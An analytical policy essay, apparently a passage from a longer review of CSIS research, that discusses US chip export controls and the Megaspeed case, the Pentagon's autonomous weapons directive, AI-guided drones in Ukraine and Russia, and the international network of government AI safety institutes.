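In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi argued in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States had yet to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

### Chips outside China

Allen was right in 2022 to worry about Chinese companies using foreign data centers. He expected smuggling, but the companies could often rent the chips and use them over the internet instead. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

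Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how large this business became. Grunewald relays reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, which is still an allegation under criminal investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments.

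Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Nobody can count a hidden trade exactly, but even if the true figures are half these estimates, the controls have leaked badly. The trade also shows that Chinese companies are still eager to get Nvidia's best chips, whatever Beijing thinks of the H200. The submarine comparison leaves out this difference between the government and its companies.

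BIS was known to lack money and staff, and Axios (2022) reported on another CSIS paper about the problem. Staffing may not have been the main problem in the Megaspeed case, however. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed an Entity List designation for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the list on November 23, 2026. Export control expert Chris McGuire said the listing had no effect because it left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

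A week earlier, on November 16, BIS had issued a broader rule. It restricts Chinese AI developers' ability to rent American computing power in foreign data centers and requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where the risk of smuggling is high. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The rule came a little over four years after Allen first warned about data centers abroad. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign data centers to use a tool that checks where their chips are.

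### The military argument and the next few years

Allen's case for the controls is still mainly military. On December 2, 2026, he explained to NPR why advanced American chips in China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). The H200 approvals make that argument more pressing, since the Pentagon says some of the approved buyers have ties to the Chinese military. The license terms forbid military use, but Janet Egan calls preventing it "virtually impossible" in CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026).

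How much tighter controls could still achieve depends heavily on China's own factories. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under the tighter one, Washington enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

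| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and computing power is not a direct measure of AI quality. But the projected American lead is the same size with loose chip controls and weak Chinese factories as with tight chip controls and strong Chinese factories. This fits what Allen told the Senate in 2025, that controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than controls on chips.

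## Work on military AI and on government AI safety institutes

In arguing for chip controls, Allen assumes that AI will matter a great deal in war. CSIS has also studied how armed forces use AI and which rules they follow. In 2022, Allen wrote about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and Kateryna Bondar has since studied both sides of the drone war in Ukraine. A separate 2024 paper contains advice for the government institutes that test advanced AI.

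### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's stated purpose was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful.

Many people, including senior officers, believed that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons banned them or required a human to approve every attack. Allen wrote the CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* to correct them, before the Wadhwani AI Center existed. An Army colonel responsible for counter-drone technology, for example, had said that policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. Allen replied that the directive has no such rule and never uses the phrase "human in the loop".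 It also exempted some of the uses of autonomy that the colonel thought it forbade.

The directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, though it may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target.

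Neither definition mentions AI. Allen's example of an autonomous weapon that needs only ordinary software is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles an area for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then attacks the source. A hypersonic missile that used AI only to improve its flight path would not count as autonomous.

Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are. Under the 2012 text, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that the weapon met 11 requirements, in addition to the usual legal, safety and ethical ones. The general standard is that the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and "appropriate" can be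 interpreted broadly. Army Recognition quotes the standard from the Pentagon's announcement of a later revision.

Allen thought that perhaps the best proof of the review's rigor was that nobody had tried to pass it, but there are other possible explanations. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need. Allen's own evidence suggests that officers may also have not proposed weapons because they thought they were banned.

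### The 2023 revision

Allen wanted the department to keep the policy but clarify what "AI-enabled" means for a weapon's status, how the review treats retraining, which features make a weapon autonomous, and which weapons need the review.

Retraining was the most practical problem. A machine learning model gets worse as the battlefield changes, so its developers have to keep training it on new data. If three senior Pentagon officials had to approve the weapon again after every update, it would soon be out of date. Allen suggested that the reviewers approve the method of producing and testing updates, and say in advance which new features would require another review. He wrote that car regulators treat software updates similarly.

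The department reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it prohibited no particular weapon. Lawfare also found the substance close to the original, but thought the new text was clearer about which systems need extra scrutiny. The new directive includes a flowchart of the review process, much like the diagram Allen had asked for. It also sets up a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). CNAS (2023) compared the two versions and noted that the new one refers to "armed platforms", which makes clear that it does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone.

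Allen got at least some of the clarity he wanted, but it is unclear whether he contributed to it. The department had announced the update before he wrote, and Horowitz had already said the basic approach was sound.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch (2023) wants prohibitions in law. It objected that the revised directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones, or police and border agencies. It also asked the department to make its reviews transparent and limit the waivers. Campaigners for a ban commonly also argue that a machine cannot weigh civilian lives against a military gain, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when it kills the wrong people.

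The most direct objection to Directive 3000.09 is that it is only a policy, which is easier to change than a statute or treaty would be. The department can waive most of the review, and a president can order a new text, as Trump did in June 2026.

Allen does not respond directly to the campaigners in his commentary, but some of his points could begin a reply. He writes that dozens of militaries already use autonomous missile defenses and cyber weapons, and that most governments accept them. Eight years of talks at the United Nations had not produced an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Russia might use such weapons in Ukraine, he adds, which could make the United States want them too.

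The first two points show that a ban would be hard to write, but a treaty could exempt missile defenses. The third point is more serious, because a ban that Russia ignored would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. That point also depends on what is happening in Ukraine, which is Bondar's subject.

### Drones in Ukraine

Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The officials wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more troops. But Bondar found no fully autonomous warfare. Even in a December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi that used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people operated the machines by remote control.

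AI mostly took over particular tasks, the most important being the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot flies a small drone by video to the target area, finds a vehicle and flips a switch. Onboard software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. The link often fails because Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 meters. A drone that locks on from a kilometer away can fly through the jamming without further input from its pilot.

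Under the American definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a human chose the target, so the Pentagon could field one without the senior review.

According to the study, autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which reduces the drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. The gain would be smaller for very skilled pilots. Operators told Bondar that missions with cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. For a pilot at 50 percent, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be about one and a half times as good, not the "three to four times" in the study's summary. The software also helps more with hitting a tank at all than with hitting its weakest point. Some of the people Bondar interviewed sell these systems, so the higher figures warrant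 some caution.

AI also sorts intelligence. Software picks out the live drone videos with the most activity so that analysts watch those first. A network of microphones called Zvook, at about $500 a station, recognizes drones and missiles by their sound and usually puts them on the military's shared map within 12 seconds. Another system, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts the useful parts. Its founder estimated that it saves 99 percent of the labor, and the study's summary repeats the figure without attribution. Bondar's earlier report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, also describes uses in mine clearance, training and damage assessment.

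Humans still decided whether to attack, and few of Ukraine's drones had much AI. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Nover's interview about the study, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, reported Bondar's view that "killer robots" were not in use in Ukraine, at least not yet.

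### Russia's military AI

A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably crossed that line.

The first of two 2026 papers, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the software that connects commanders, sensors and weapons. Bondar used Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, many of them run by engineers and volunteers who support the war. After two decades of trying to build one system for its whole military, Russia shifted its effort during the war to smaller programs for particular jobs. One of these, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into artillery coordinates and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. A Russian colonel said drones now carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. Russian doctrine limits AI to advising commanders.

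In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) found that doctrine did not reliably reflect battlefield practice. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found enough computing power to run AI software, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drones. The drones also flew through jamming, seemed to choose their own targets, and coordinated in groups using visual markings.

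The drone had no radio, so nobody could control it after launch. That alone does not show that it chose what to hit, since an older cruise missile can also fly to a set location without help. The conclusion that the drone chose its target depends on the computer and on how the drones behaved. "Likely" seems about right for that conclusion, as much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

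The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded any, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen them.

Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and less than 9 percent came from China. American firms supplied 57 percent of the processors. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, so controls aimed at data center chips would do little to stop this trade.

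### Redefining autonomous weapons

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner the week of the deadline, argued that the Pentagon should build human control into weapons instead of relying on a definition.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande argued that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that directs hundreds of drones at once. They wanted the directive's definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

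This follows from the existing test, which depends on what the human does, not on what the weapon is made of. But according to the brief, the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader and could include software that only identifies vehicles for an analyst. Allen raised a similar problem in 2022, when he asked whether better software in one sensor would make the whole F-35 program an AI weapons program. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the present definitions.

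The brief is also inconsistent about Russia. It says that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both claims could be true if "true" autonomy means that a drone can take a general goal and work out the whole mission, while "fully autonomous" follows the directive's test, which requires only that the drone select and attack a target. The distinction matters because the brief uses the Russian example to argue that the United States must start experimenting now.

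Bondar and Mande also wanted the military to own software that could direct drones from any manufacturer or service, and they proposed that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, build it. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a full Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the next steps in December. Hegseth had told Congress in April, more than a month before the CSIS brief came out, that a smaller command was on the way, so the idea did not originate with the brief.

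### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Seven leading AI companies agreed to let the British institute test their next models before release, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

In October 2024, Allen and Georgia Adamson published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* at CSIS, a month before a new network of government AI safety institutes first met. Its members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Allen and Adamson listed nine tasks for the institutes, including research, testing, writing safety guidelines and encouraging innovation. Only the EU's AI Office could also investigate companies for breaking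 the rules.

Most of the established AI safety institutes had 20 to 30 staff and budgets of about $10 million a year. CSIS's sources put the British institute's budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The Centre for Future Generations listed £100 million for the British institute, with funding secured until 2030, and $10 million for the American institute in 2024/25.

Allen and Adamson compared AI safety to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. They also argued that the United States should help write any standards, because nearly all the most advanced developers were American and the standards would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft paid for the paper. That October it had also signed a letter asking Congress to give the American institute a basis in law, so it had a clear interest in the institute's future, though the paper's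 case for shared standards does not depend on Microsoft's.

The main recommendations were these:

- **Goals.** Start with a few achievable projects, publish a mission and a research agenda, and then develop common methods for testing models.
- **Leadership.** Give more say to members that contribute more money, staff and expertise. The United States should earn the leading role this way.
- **Membership.** Stay open to new countries, but require them to show that they have enough expertise to contribute.
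- **Meetings.** Meet about every six months, and keep using the international AI summits as the main public venue.

The paper did not propose a budget for the network or a formula for sharing costs.

The November meeting in San Francisco went much as Allen and Adamson had hoped. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), members issued a mission statement, which Longterm Wiki quotes, and jointly tested a model in several languages. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that the American institute would chair the network.

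None of this proves that anyone followed the CSIS paper. The US government had launched the network and had said in September that the meeting would set priorities for joint work. Adan, Guest and Araujo had also offered similar advice before the meeting. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they wanted the network to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and benefited from cooperation.

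Delegates also announced $11 million for research, mainly on the risks of AI-generated content such as deepfakes. SIIA, a software industry group, reported that South Korea had promised $7.2 million over four years and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $3.8 million, with more support from Australia's national science agency and several private funders. The money was for particular projects, so it did little to settle who would pay for the network's regular work. The Trump administration dismantled USAID a few months later.

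The proposed membership test might have excluded some founding members if it had measured capacity strictly. Kenya and Australia were already members, but neither had said clearly whether it would set up an institute.

Political changes soon made other parts of the paper outdated. Allen and Adamson had noticed that the AI summits were turning from safety toward adoption, and had advised the institutes to present safety as a way to build trust and speed up innovation. Governments went further and removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The institutes' network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name fits the paper's advice to work on common testing methods, but the institutes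 had already been set up to test models.
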